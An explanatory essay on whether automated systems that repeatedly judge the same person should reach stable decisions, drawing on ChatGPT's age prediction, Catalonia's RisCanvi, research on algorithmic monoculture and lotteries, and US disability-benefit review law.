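# Consistency over time in AI systems that repeatedly judge the same person

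## What does it mean to decide about the same person repeatedly?

Automated systems often judge the same person more than once. Lenders rescore borrowers, benefit agencies review claimants, prisons re-evaluate inmates, and some online services keep re-estimating whether a user is an adult. A *reassessment* is a new decision about a person whom the same institution or system has already judged on the same question. Consistency over time concerns whether a reassessment should agree with earlier decisions, whether those decisions should influence it, and what the institution owes the person when the answer changes.

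OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a familiar case. OpenAI runs a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and its predictions can change over time, according to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An account that someone has used as an adult's may therefore move into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the move as automatic. The model's signals include the general topics the user talks about, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) also lists usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI treats the prediction as an extra check on the birth date entered at sign-up, so that date does not settle the question. YouTube also estimates whether users are under 18, regardless of the birth date on their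 accounts.

When an account moves into the teen version, the user keeps it but loses access to sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, among other things. The user gets an email and a prompt inside ChatGPT to verify their age. Adults can verify at any time through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or a government ID (in Italy it may ask for both). Once Persona confirms the user is 18 or older, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction. In describing the notice, OpenAI doesn't mention any reason specific to the account, such as which signal changed the estimate.

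Users get more warning when they move in the other direction, from the teen version to the adult one. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* promises notice about a week before the teen protections end, then a reminder, and a way for someone still under 18 to stop the change. Both arrangements lean towards protecting a possible minor, which fits OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. This can inconvenience adults whom the system misjudges. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult subscribers stuck in the teen version, and users who would rather cancel than upload a selfie. The system also mistook roughly 12 percent of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. These error rates don't measure consistency, since a system that took the same minor for an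 adult every day would be consistent but wrong.

### Scores, thresholds and versions

Most scoring systems work in two steps. A model turns information about a person into a number, the score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Prisons in Catalonia have used one such system, RisCanvi, since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes its statistical formula, which predicts an inmate's risk of returning to prison from 20 fixed facts, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 that can change, such as level of education. Thresholds then sort inmates into low, medium and high risk, and the risk level feeds into decisions on parole and the conditions of imprisonment. A tiny change in a score near a threshold can therefore change the decision, even though much larger changes far from a threshold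 have no effect.

The formula comes from *training*, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. For RisCanvi, the outcome is whether a released inmate entered prison under a new sentence within five years. *Retraining* repeats this process with newer data or a different method and produces a new *model version*. The new version can change what happens to a particular person even if it is no better or worse overall. Singh and Castillo point out that many equally accurate models can fit the same history and still disagree about individuals, although the models they built for Catalonia agreed considerably more than they would have in the theoretical worst case. Engineers call the share of identical cases that two versions of a model decide differently *churn*.

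Language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, add two complications, sampling and memory. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Because of this *sampling*, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A model's *retest disagreement* is the share of cases that one unchanged version decides differently when given the identical case again. A language model by itself also carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so companies that want to give it a *memory* of a user save notes or old conversations and add them to its input later.

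### Four causes of a reversal

All of this fits into one line. Write the decision about a person at time t as

d_t = h_t(x_t, m_t, e_t)

x_t is the current facts about the person as the system receives them, m_t is the stored record (earlier evidence, earlier verdicts and saved notes), and e_t is chance. The function h_t is the model in force at the time, including its threshold. A *reversal* is a reassessment whose outcome differs from the previous one, in either direction. If the decision d_t differs from the one before it, at least one of x_t, m_t, e_t and h_t must have changed.

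The age case illustrates each of them. In an example with invented numbers, the age model gives scores from 0 to 1, any account at 0.5 or above goes to the teen version, and a 40-year-old's account scored 0.46 last month.

The facts (x) can change. The user starts helping a daughter with algebra late in the evening, the topics and hours shift, and the score rises to 0.53. The user is no younger, and the score rose only because the evidence changed in a misleading way.

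The model (h) can also change. OpenAI says it refines its age model continuously. A new version might give more weight to late-night use and score the same account, with the same habits, at 0.53. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would have the same effect on this user without changing the score.

The stored record (m) helps the user here. Once the user passes Persona's check, the account returns to the adult version, even if the topics, the hours and the model have not changed, because the record now holds a verified age. Whoever designs the system decides how long a record lasts. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026), which deals with criminal records, contrasts a human judge, who cannot stop weighing what she remembers, with a model whose classifications can expire unless someone deliberately regenerates them. If a verified age expired after a year,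 the system would go back to predicting our 40-year-old's age.

That leaves chance (e). OpenAI does not say whether its age model involves any randomness, and many scoring models involve none. But a language model that guessed the user's age from their conversations could produce 0.46 on Monday and 0.53 on Tuesday from the same text. Something similar happens in hiring. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score the same CVs seven times from 0 to 100, then divided the scores into "fit" and "not fit". Two OpenAI language models rated some candidates "fit" in one run and "not fit" in another. Laya, a model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text, gave identical results every time. The researchers could not turn off the randomness in OpenAI's models, which accept only the default sampling setting when their reasoning mode is on.

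An applicant can drop off a five-person shortlist because another applicant's score went up, so when a decision depends on rank, x has to include the competitors.

An *unexplained reversal* is a change of decision that no relevant change in the person, the evidence or the announced rules accounts for. Reversals by chance always count, as do those caused by a silent model update. The reversal in the algebra homework example strictly does not, because the evidence changed, even though it pointed the wrong way. Because nobody gets younger, a switch from adult to teen proves that one of the two decisions was wrong, unless the account has changed hands, but it does not show which. By contrast, two opposite decisions about someone's credit or risk of reoffending could both have been right when the institution made them.

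Past decisions can also affect the four inputs. A user in the teen version gets more refusals and different content, which may change what that user talks about and therefore the next x. This would be a *feedback loop*, a process in which a system's decisions change the data used for its later decisions.

### Stability, path independence and explanation

People who complain that a system is inconsistent may be asking for any of three things.

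*Stability* means that the decision stays the same as long as the relevant facts about the person do. A new model version or random variation in the system's output should not change the decision.

*Path independence* means that the decision depends on the relevant facts now known, not on the order in which they arrived or on the system's own earlier verdicts. Two people with different histories but the same relevant facts today should get the same decision. The record m may still matter, but only as a store of facts. If the system once judged someone to be a teenager, that judgment adds no evidence about the person's age beyond whatever led to it.

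*Explanation over time* means that when the decision changes, the institution can tell the person what changed and how that altered the outcome. A reason for today's decision is not enough. For example, "You often use the service late at night" may be the true reason an account is in the teen version, but it may still baffle an owner who also used the service late at night last month, when the account was in the adult version.

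A fixed formula with no randomness, applied only to current relevant facts, is both stable and path independent because the same x always gives the same d. The two demands can conflict once models change or scores fluctuate. Suppose two account holders, Priya and Tom, both score 0.55 today. Last month Priya scored 0.3 and had the adult version, while Tom scored 0.7 and had the teen version. To prevent accounts from flipping back and forth, the designers move an adult account to the teen version only at 0.6 or above, and release a teen account only below 0.4. This gap is a *buffer zone*, in which the score needed to gain a status is higher than the score at which it is lost. Small fluctuations no longer flip accounts back and forth, and Priya and Tom both keep the versions they had. The rule gains this stability by giving up path independence, since Priya and Tom now have the same score but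 are treated differently only because of what the system decided before.

Suppose the designers drop the buffer zone, delete all earlier verdicts and have a language model score each account afresh every day against a single threshold of 0.5. The system is now path independent, because Priya's and Tom's histories no longer count. It is also unstable, because an account that hovers around 0.5 will change category from one day to the next. These changes are harder to explain, too. The company could tell Tom under the buffer zone that his score had not yet fallen far enough, but it would now have to tell some users that their category changed because of random variation in the model's scoring. Logging and disclosing every random draw would satisfy the demand for explanation, but accounts near the threshold would still change category just as often.

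### The same person twice, or two similar people

Much of the research on fair algorithms compares how a system treats different people. *Individual fairness*, for example, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) notes that the original definition applies to a batch of decisions and ignores when each was made. An agency can therefore satisfy it on any given day and still treat every person inconsistently over time. If the agency tightens its rules on 1 January and reopens every file, any two claimants with the same facts get the same treatment on 2 January, but thousands of them have lost a benefit even though nothing in their lives has changed. If it never reopens a file, each claimant's decision is stable, but two people with the same facts get different decisions because one applied in December and the other in January.

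The 2018 paper defines two kinds of fairness over time. Under "fairness-across-time", similar people get similar treatment no matter when they arrive. The weaker "fairness-in-hindsight" lets a lender treat later applicants better than similar earlier ones, but not worse. Both definitions compare different people, but they can apply to one person if we treat the same borrower last year and this year as two similar applicants. Fairness-across-time then requires stable decisions, while fairness-in-hindsight allows reversals only in the person's favour. The definitions are harder to apply to age prediction, because getting the adult version benefits an adult but may harm a child.

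The same distinction applies to human judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) distinguishes wanting one judge to decide the same way on the same information from wanting different judges to agree. The researchers fitted models to each judge's decisions and tested them on other judges' cases. Models that described Judge 16 failed to describe Judges 1 and 8, but Judge 2's models described Judge 3 well. If a defendant comes before Judge 16 one year and Judge 8 the next, h has changed, so the outcome may change even though each judge has been consistent.

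### How often to judge

Someone also has to choose how much time passes between one judgment and the next. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) counts the frequency of judgment among the design choices in an automated system, along with how long a decision takes and when the system intervenes. He distinguishes detecting infringement, which means checking whether someone has broken a rule, from assessment, which means placing a person on a scale such as creditworthiness. Checking an ankle monitor's position more often just makes it a more precise tripwire. Assessing a person more often, Susser argues, turns the assessment into a set of tripwires, where each data point counts immediately, the wider context counts for less, and people have less time to notice a misstep and make up for it. RisCanvi evaluations are due every six months in principle, though Singh and Castillo found longer gaps for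 most inmates. OpenAI gives no interval for its age predictions.

Judging a person more often also gives a system's existing instability more chances to change the outcome. Suppose each reassessment carries an independent 1 percent risk of a reversal by chance. Someone judged twice a year has about a 2 percent risk of at least one such reversal in that year. For someone judged weekly, the risk is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41 percent. Real risks are less evenly spread, because random variation matters mostly to people whose scores are close to a threshold, and those people will tend to face repeated reversals.

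## Should a system's judgments about one person stay the same?

Suppose a benefits agency uses a scoring model to decide who qualifies for disability support. In March the agency approves a claimant called Amina. In September it scores her again and rejects her, although her health, her income and the published rules haven't changed. Most people would say the agency has treated her badly, but they might give different reasons, which don't all support the same duty.

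### Equal treatment, plans and facts

One reason is equal treatment. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. An institution should treat like cases alike.
2. A person whose relevant facts have not changed is a like case on both occasions.
3. So the institution should decide the same way on both occasions.

The second premise depends on what counts as relevant. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) follow the legal scholar Peter Westen in pointing out that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not at basketball. For the purpose of disability support, Amina in September is just like Amina in March. But when a decision depends on how applicants rank, stronger competitors can make a second application a different case.

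Even when both premises hold, the argument doesn't settle whether the agency should approve Amina or refuse her. Refusing her in both months would be just as consistent. Creel and Hellman make the same point about different people, arguing that if a tool wrongly rejects one applicant, treating like cases alike means wrongly rejecting everyone like that applicant. Equal treatment also matters less between two decisions about the same person than between decisions about two people. If the agency approves Amina but refuses a neighbour with the same condition, the neighbour can complain that Amina got the money with no better claim to it. If it approves every such claimant one year and refuses them all the next, nobody can make that complaint, though Amina can still object that she was counting on the money.

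Another reason for institutions to keep their decisions stable is that people make plans around them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules which change too often fail as law, because people cannot guide their conduct by them. Joseph Raz similarly argued in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) that laws should be fairly stable so that people can plan ahead. The same reasoning applies to individual decisions. People reasonably rely on what an institution has decided about them, and an unexpected reversal can ruin their plans. Amina, for example, may have signed a lease that she can afford only with the support. The institution should therefore not reverse a decision without a good reason.

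But Fuller and Raz were writing about rules, and a rule can stay the same while decisions under it change. Enough warning can also protect people's plans, which is one use of the week's notice that ChatGPT users get before their teen protections end. Relying on something doesn't always create a right to it, either. Creel and Hellman imagine an employer who advertises certain qualifications, interviews three people who have them, then realises that the job calls for something else and hires somebody different. They don't think the employer has wronged the three applicants. Amina's claim is stronger than the applicants' because she already had the support and was living on it. But the planning argument mostly protects decisions in a person's favour, since an approval in September would hardly have upset Amina's plans if the agency had refused her in March.

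The reversal is also evidence that something went wrong. If the facts and the rules settle whether Amina qualifies, one of the two decisions was mistaken. Otherwise, something else determined the outcome, such as chance or the agency's choice between two equally accurate models. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a growing number of scholars think this dependence on the choice of model threatens the legitimacy of automated decisions, because an institution will struggle to justify refusing someone whom an equally defensible model would have approved. The paper adds that researchers have rarely tested whether such differences between models still affect the outcome when a human makes the final decision.

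This gives the agency a reason to look into Amina's case, but it doesn't show which decision was wrong. The same is true when an account switches from adult to teen. A system with no reversals may still be inaccurate.

### Correcting mistakes

Consistency can preserve a mistake. Suppose the agency refused Amina in March because its software recorded her monthly income as her weekly income, and a clerk spots the error in September. Nothing about Amina has changed, so a strict duty to repeat earlier decisions would require the agency to refuse her again. That would be wrong, and none of the arguments for stability supports a second refusal. Her case was never like those of people who really earn the recorded amount, none of her plans depend on a refusal, and the first decision did not follow from the facts.

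A duty of stability therefore has to give way to correction, but an institution can call any reversal a correction. It should at least be able to name the mistake, such as a wrong input, a misapplied rule or a flaw in the old model that affected this person. A new model's better overall record doesn't meet that standard by itself. Suppose the agency's new model disagrees with its old one about 100 out of 1,000 claimants, and the new model is right about 55 of those 100. The new model is one percentage point more accurate overall, but if the agency follows it, 45 claimants will lose a correct decision and get an incorrect one. The agency may still have good reason to adopt the new model, but it can't tell any particular claimant, based on overall accuracy alone, that the change corrected a mistake in their case.

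There are good reasons to demand stronger evidence, and more warning, before the agency corrects a mistake against Amina than before it corrects one in her favour. Withdrawing support disrupts a life that she has arranged around it, while granting it disrupts very little. The agency also made the mistake, and it can usually absorb the loss more easily than she can. The case for requiring equally strong grounds is that a wrong approval is as inaccurate as a wrong refusal, and money that goes to someone who doesn't qualify is not available for someone who does.

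They are not good reasons to rule out such corrections altogether, as fairness-in-hindsight would if an agency applied it strictly to one person. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5 percent of unqualified claimants at each yearly review, with errors independent from year to year, and the agency never withdraws an approval. After ten years, about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10) of the unqualified claimants will be receiving support, compared with about 5 percent if the agency followed each year's new judgment.

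How much stronger the grounds should be depends on who suffers if the favourable decision was wrong. If Amina receives support she doesn't qualify for, taxpayers share the loss. If a prison wrongly rates an inmate as low risk, someone else may become the victim of a crime, and if a chatbot company wrongly treats a child as an adult, the child is at risk. Reliance on the earlier decision therefore counts for less in those two cases than in Amina's. The agency also needs weaker grounds to stop Amina's payments from next month than to make her repay money she has already spent.

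### Rejection everywhere

Correcting a mistake depends on someone noticing it. A stable but arbitrary rule can reject the same person repeatedly without arousing suspicion, because each rejection matches the last. A rejected borrower can normally try another lender, but if that lender uses the same model and the model is perfectly stable, the borrower will get the same answer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Later researchers have extended the term to similar algorithms.

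Creel and Hellman examine the problem in hiring and lending. They begin by arguing that a single arbitrary rejection wrongs no one. A lender that turns away good borrowers because of a poor screening tool serves its own interests badly, but applicants have no right to have it serve those interests well. They make exceptions for discrimination, broken promises and areas such as criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate. Their conclusion covers only institutions that are free to choose their own criteria. It would not excuse the agency in Amina's case, because the rules set the criteria for disability support and anyone who meets them is entitled to that support.

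Their view changes when the same rejection recurs across a whole sector. Machine learning models often pick up accidental patterns in their training data. One system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans was relying on the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, so the word was associated with the disease. A hiring model could likewise learn to reject graduates of a particular college because the few in its training data happened to do badly. If one employer uses such a model, those graduates miss out on one job. If most employers buy it, or train their own models on the same data, they may find no work in the field at all.

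Creel and Hellman call this *systemic exclusion*. They argue that a harm this large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that helps employers find good workers may not be justified if it shuts the same people out everywhere. They would therefore rather break up the pattern of repeated rejection than try to remove every arbitrary feature.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this pattern by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if each system's failures fell on people at random. For example, if two lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of good borrowers, both would reject the same 1 percent by chance. If both actually reject the same 4 percent, the ratio is 4.

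The researchers then trained sets of models on credit and census records. In some sets all the models learned from the same records, and in others each model learned from separate records from the same source. The average error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared records generally had a higher ratio, meaning their mistakes fell on the same people more often. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed this. So would anyone who checked only for racial disparities, because in the census data the shared mistakes clustered on particular individuals but hardly at all on racial groups.

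The effect was not universal. Bommasani and colleagues found that, in a test on celebrity photographs, models built from one pre-trained model overlapped less in their mistakes than models trained from scratch. The models in each set also predicted different things about a person, such as employment and health insurance coverage. The experiments therefore support the idea that sharing data can concentrate errors, but they don't show how often several employers would reject the same applicant.

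Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, come closer to answering that question. They had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated job markets in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3 percent (0.75^20) would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, three quarters would get none, so using different models still helped.

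Some of those CVs may simply have been a poor match for the job. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, help separate deserved rejections from undeserved ones. They gave ten language models pairs of candidates and asked which one to call back for an interview. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6 percent before post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3 percent after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more for reasons other than demographic bias, probably because they had become better at judging qualifications, as an employer would want.

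But Bone and colleagues also changed the names and graduation years on otherwise identical profiles, so qualifications could not explain any difference in exclusion rates. The rate was 20.1 percent for profiles that suggested an older candidate and 14.5 percent for those that suggested a younger one.

### Holding a lottery

Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models of similar quality and picking one at random for each decision, so that the same person isn't rejected every time. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. Each model makes one mistake in a thousand, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If employers draw a model at random each time, Juan and Alice will each get some interviews, with no loss of accuracy.

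Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that when a resource is scarce, fairness often requires an element of chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed for reasons of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51 percent chance of surviving with it while the other has a 49 percent chance. Giving it to the first patient outright leaves the second with no chance of getting it, although their claims are almost equal. Broome would hold a lottery that gives the patient with the stronger claim better odds. The survival estimates are also uncertain, so the second patient may have the stronger claim.

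Jain and colleagues adapt an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, that a lottery among everyone might give a kidney to a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival over a patient with a 99 percent chance. They therefore propose a *partial lottery*, which accepts the strongest claims, rejects the weakest, and chooses at random among those near the cutoff.

They estimated what would be lost by doing this, using records of about 78,000 unemployed people in Switzerland. They imagined a support programme with places for a quarter of these people, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. If the places went to the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63 percent would go to people in the target group. Since 44 percent of everyone in the data belonged to that group, the predictions were useful but far from precise.

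Jain and colleagues gave half the places to the people at highest risk and drew lots for the rest among people on either side of the cutoff. The share of places that went to the target group fell by only 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they trained 11 models on random samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. People whom only some of the models ranked there entered a lottery, and their odds rose with the number of models that did so. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places, and the target group's share fell by only 0.2 points.

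Outcomes in such a lottery are unstable by design. If the programme ran one every year, someone whose circumstances never changed might win a place one year and lose it the next, which the earlier definition would count as an unexplained reversal. But the person's chance of a place can stay stable. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a lottery in which the chance of selection rises linearly with estimated quality until it reaches 100 percent. If the chance is zero at a score of 60 and 100 percent at 80, a candidate whose score moves from 70 to 71 goes from a 50 percent chance to 55 percent. With a fixed cutoff at 70.5, the same change would turn certain rejection into certain acceptance.

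### Ten applications

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the harm of shared algorithms. An example shows where they and the critics disagree. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten applications, and each application has a 30 percent chance of success. If the results are independent, a person's chance of failing every time is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so about 970 people succeed at least once. If all ten institutions follow one fixed verdict on each person, about 300 people succeed every time and the other 700 never do.

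| | Independent draws | One fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in total | about 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People with at least one approval | about 972 | 300 |
| People with no approval | about 28 | 700 |

Randomising does not create more approvals. It spreads the same number among more people.

If the approvals are offers of full-time jobs, however, each person can accept only one, so the fixed verdict fills 300 jobs and the independent draws fill 972. The comparison therefore assumes about three times as many jobs in one market as in the other. If both have only 300 jobs, the firms using independent draws must cut the chance of success to about 3.5 percent per application, and 700 people will go without work either way. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm may change who is left out but not how many. Using many algorithms also doesn't guarantee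 a good candidate a job. Someone whom every firm ranks second will get nothing if each firm has one job and a different favourite.

The example looks different if the ten applications are spread over ten years. Suppose there are 300 one-year jobs each year and everyone reapplies. With a fresh, equal lottery every year, 97 percent of people will hold a job at least once, whereas a fixed ranking will give the same 300 people a job every year.

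Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will account for recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking will change. They add that a collection of different algorithms can also leave out the same people year after year. Both points are fair, but a duty of stability concerns people whose relevant facts have not changed, and the first point does not help them. A lottery would give them a new chance each year.

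People with weaker claims may not deserve such a chance. Hedden and Raghavan note that Broome offers no real argument for it, and they suggest that fairness may require only that jobs go to the people with the strongest claims. Even if Broome is right, a system without chance can come closer to his ideal than a crude lottery does. If two candidates' fair chances are 90 and 10 percent, choosing the first for certain is closer to that than tossing a coin. This is a good objection to giving everyone equal odds, but a much weaker one to a partial lottery, which gives better odds to people with stronger claims and decides clear cases without chance.

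Applicants can also benefit when firms share an algorithm. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, people who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

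Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can hire worse people on average by sharing an algorithm than by using their own separate judgments, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm alone. The second firm to hire gains no new information from a ranking that the first has already used. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but point out that a shared system could average many separate assessments. That arrangement produced the best hires in their simulations, though they doubt it would always be practical.

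Hedden and Raghavan's answer to the exclusion argument depends on scarcity, but some decisions allocate things that aren't scarce. Adult chatbot accounts, for example, are unlimited. If several companies bought the same age model, an adult whom it misjudged would lose access to the adult version of all their services, and nobody else would gain an account. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge such cases, conceding that fewer actors would win anything if all film awards used one ranking. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

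Randomising would be a poor remedy for the age model, however, because repeated chances also help people who ought to fail. Suppose a model mistakes 12 percent of minors for adults, the rate in the press report about OpenAI's system, and its errors are independent across attempts. About 72 percent of minors who try ten times will then pass at least once (1 − 0.88^10). A misjudged adult instead needs better evidence, such as an ID check. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal for a related reason. A court should decide whether an accusation is true, and defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals.

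### The duty that survives

When an institution reassesses someone whose relevant facts have not changed, it should reach the same decision unless it has a good reason to change it that applies to that person. Good reasons include a mistake the institution can identify, new evidence, and an announced change in the rules. Random variation in the model's scoring is not a good reason, and neither is a different answer from a new model. The institution needs stronger grounds, and should give more warning, when the change goes against the person, unless keeping the earlier decision would put someone in danger.

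An institution can use a lottery to allocate something scarce without breaching this duty if it announces the lottery in advance and limits it to people whose claims are close. The institution then owes people whose circumstances haven't changed the same chance each time, though not the same result. Amina's agency could not use this exception to explain its September refusal, because everyone who meets the criteria for disability support is supposed to get it.

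Repeatedly rejecting the same person also carries more responsibility when that person has no alternative. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a decision point people must pass through to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the more strictly it bars those who fail. A shop that refuses the same customer a loyalty card every year does little harm. But if most lenders in a country rely on one credit model, a person it misjudges may never be able to buy a home. These lenders should offer rejected applicants a second assessment using different evidence or a different model, because asking the same system again will repeat the mistake.

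## What must an institution show before it reverses an earlier decision?

Even if an institution should keep a decision unless it has a good reason to change it, it still needs a rule for who must prove that reason and what happens when nobody can. The agency reviewing Amina's disability support could follow any of three rules. Under *fresh review*, it treats her as a new applicant and asks only whether she qualifies today. Under a *presumption of continuity*, it assumes that she still qualifies until it produces some evidence that she doesn't. Under *proof of change*, it can't stop her payments until it establishes that something relevant has changed since it last approved her, or that a recognised exception applies.

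The US Social Security system, which pays benefits to people whose disabilities keep them from working, has operated under all three. Its examiners are people rather than models, but it has unusually detailed rules on when they may depart from an earlier decision.

### Fresh review in the early 1980s

Until about 1977, the agency stopped a person's benefits only if medical evidence showed improvement. As the appeals judge Sloviter recounted in *Kuzmin v. Schweiker* (1983), it then switched to fresh review and began stopping benefits whenever new evidence indicated that the person did not meet the legal definition of disability, even if their condition had not improved.

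When Congress told the Social Security Administration to check everyone without a permanent disability every three years, the agency was reviewing only about 150,000 cases a year. According to Collins and Erfle's *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984* (1985), it started the new reviews in March 1981, partly because government auditors had estimated in a draft report that up to one in five disabled workers on the rolls might be ineligible. It began with the people it thought least likely to be disabled, using profiles based on characteristics such as age and total benefits paid. About 45 percent of those it reviewed in 1981 and 1982 lost their benefits, according to *Social Security Disability Programs* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. More than half of the people removed got their benefits back on appeal.

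Even a fairly accurate fresh review can wrongly remove many people. Suppose 1,000 people receive benefits, 200 of them don't qualify, and nobody's condition has changed since the agency approved them. Examiners who judge 80 percent of each group correctly will remove 160 people who don't qualify and 160 who do, so half of the removals will be wrong. If the agency instead had to prove that a person's condition had changed, and applied that rule perfectly, all 800 people who qualify would keep their benefits. The other 200 would keep theirs too, except where the agency could show that it had approved them by mistake.

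### The argument in the courts

Joan Kuzmin had partial paralysis from childhood polio, arthritis and several other conditions. The agency found her disabled from March 1979, no longer disabled from October 1980, and disabled again from July 1982. The official who upheld the end of her benefits believed she had improved, citing a breathing test that showed "only mild" airways disease, but a test in her original file had also shown mild lung disease.

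Sloviter called this a "triple administrative flip flop" and ordered the government to pay Kuzmin for the gap. She held that once a claimant offers evidence that her condition is essentially the same, a court should presume that it is still disabling. The claimant must offer that evidence because illnesses change, so an old diagnosis is weak evidence that someone is still ill. But the agency had already decided that Kuzmin's condition prevented her from working, and fairness required it to stand by that judgment unless it had evidence of improvement or of an original mistake. In the notation used earlier, the presumption stops the agency from quietly changing h, the way it turns the facts x into a decision, while leaving open whether x has changed.

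The government defended fresh review again in the case of Freddie Rush, who had suffered severe stomach pain since ulcer surgery. One official found him still disabled in 1977. After a review that began in 1981, another official accepted that Rush still had problems but decided that he could work, noting that he had kept his usual weight and was not malnourished. The government argued that it only had to compare a claimant's current condition with the ordinary standard for disability. Arnold (1984), in *Rush v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, took this to mean that the government could end benefits even when the new evidence was practically identical to the old.

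He rejected the argument and refused to allow the responsible cabinet secretary "simply to change her mind". One of his reasons was that the agency treated its own refusals as final. It could dismiss a repeat claim without a hearing because it had turned down the first, so he thought its approvals deserved similar weight. He also quoted another court's warning that the agency could otherwise show the same evidence to one doctor after another until it got the answer it wanted. An agency that used a language model could do this in seconds by running the same file repeatedly.

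Arnold went slightly further than Sloviter, because he made the government go first, while she expected the claimant to begin by offering evidence that nothing had changed. Both, however, required fairly little of the government. Once it produced credible evidence of improvement or error, the presumption ended, and the claimant again had to persuade the court that she was disabled.

Some judges also defended fresh review. Urbom, a federal judge in Nebraska, surveyed the disagreement in 1984 and described an appeals court that preferred to look only at a person's current condition, because reconstructing each original decision would be difficult. That case involved people who had moved from state disability programmes to the federal one. Urbom had a similar claimant before him, Marjorie McAvoy, whom Nebraska had found disabled in 1960. An official had ended her benefits in the 1980s without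 considering whether she had improved. Urbom thought the old decision deserved respect and required a comparison between her earlier and current conditions, even if the old records were awkward to use.

### The medical improvement standard

Congress settled the matter in October 1984 by requiring proof of change before a person could be removed. Collins and Erfle quote the legislators' report, which shows they feared that a presumption of eligibility might make ineligible people almost impossible to remove, and that having no standard at all might allow arbitrary removals.

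Before then, examiners had considered only whether a person could work now, according to the Social Security Administration's *Legal Standard for Determining if Disability Continues* (2022). The Social Security Administration's *How we will determine whether your disability continues or ends* sets out the eight questions that examiners now work through:

1. Is the person doing substantial paid work? If so, benefits normally end, once any trial period is over.
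2. Does the person's condition match the severity of one on the agency's current list of disabling conditions? If so, benefits continue.
3. Has the condition improved medically since the last favourable decision? If not, go to question 5.
4. Has that improvement increased the person's capacity for basic work activities, such as standing or lifting? If so, go to question 6.
5. Does an exception apply? If not, benefits continue.
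6. Are all the person's current conditions, taken together, severe? If not, benefits end.
7. Can the person do work they have done before? If so, benefits end.
8. Can the person do any other work, given their age, education and experience? If so, benefits end. Otherwise, they continue.

Questions 3 to 5 look back at the earlier decision. Without them, the procedure would be a fresh review.

For question 3, examiners compare symptoms, signs that a doctor can observe, and laboratory results with those in the old file. In one of the agency's examples, a person with arthritis has improved because their fingers and wrists have not been badly swollen or painful for a year, even though their laboratory tests are still positive. Question 4 protects people whose improvement makes no practical difference. In another example, someone with poor circulation in the legs has had surgery, lost 26 pounds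 and now has less swelling, but can still stand or walk only occasionally. This person's benefits continue unless an exception applies.

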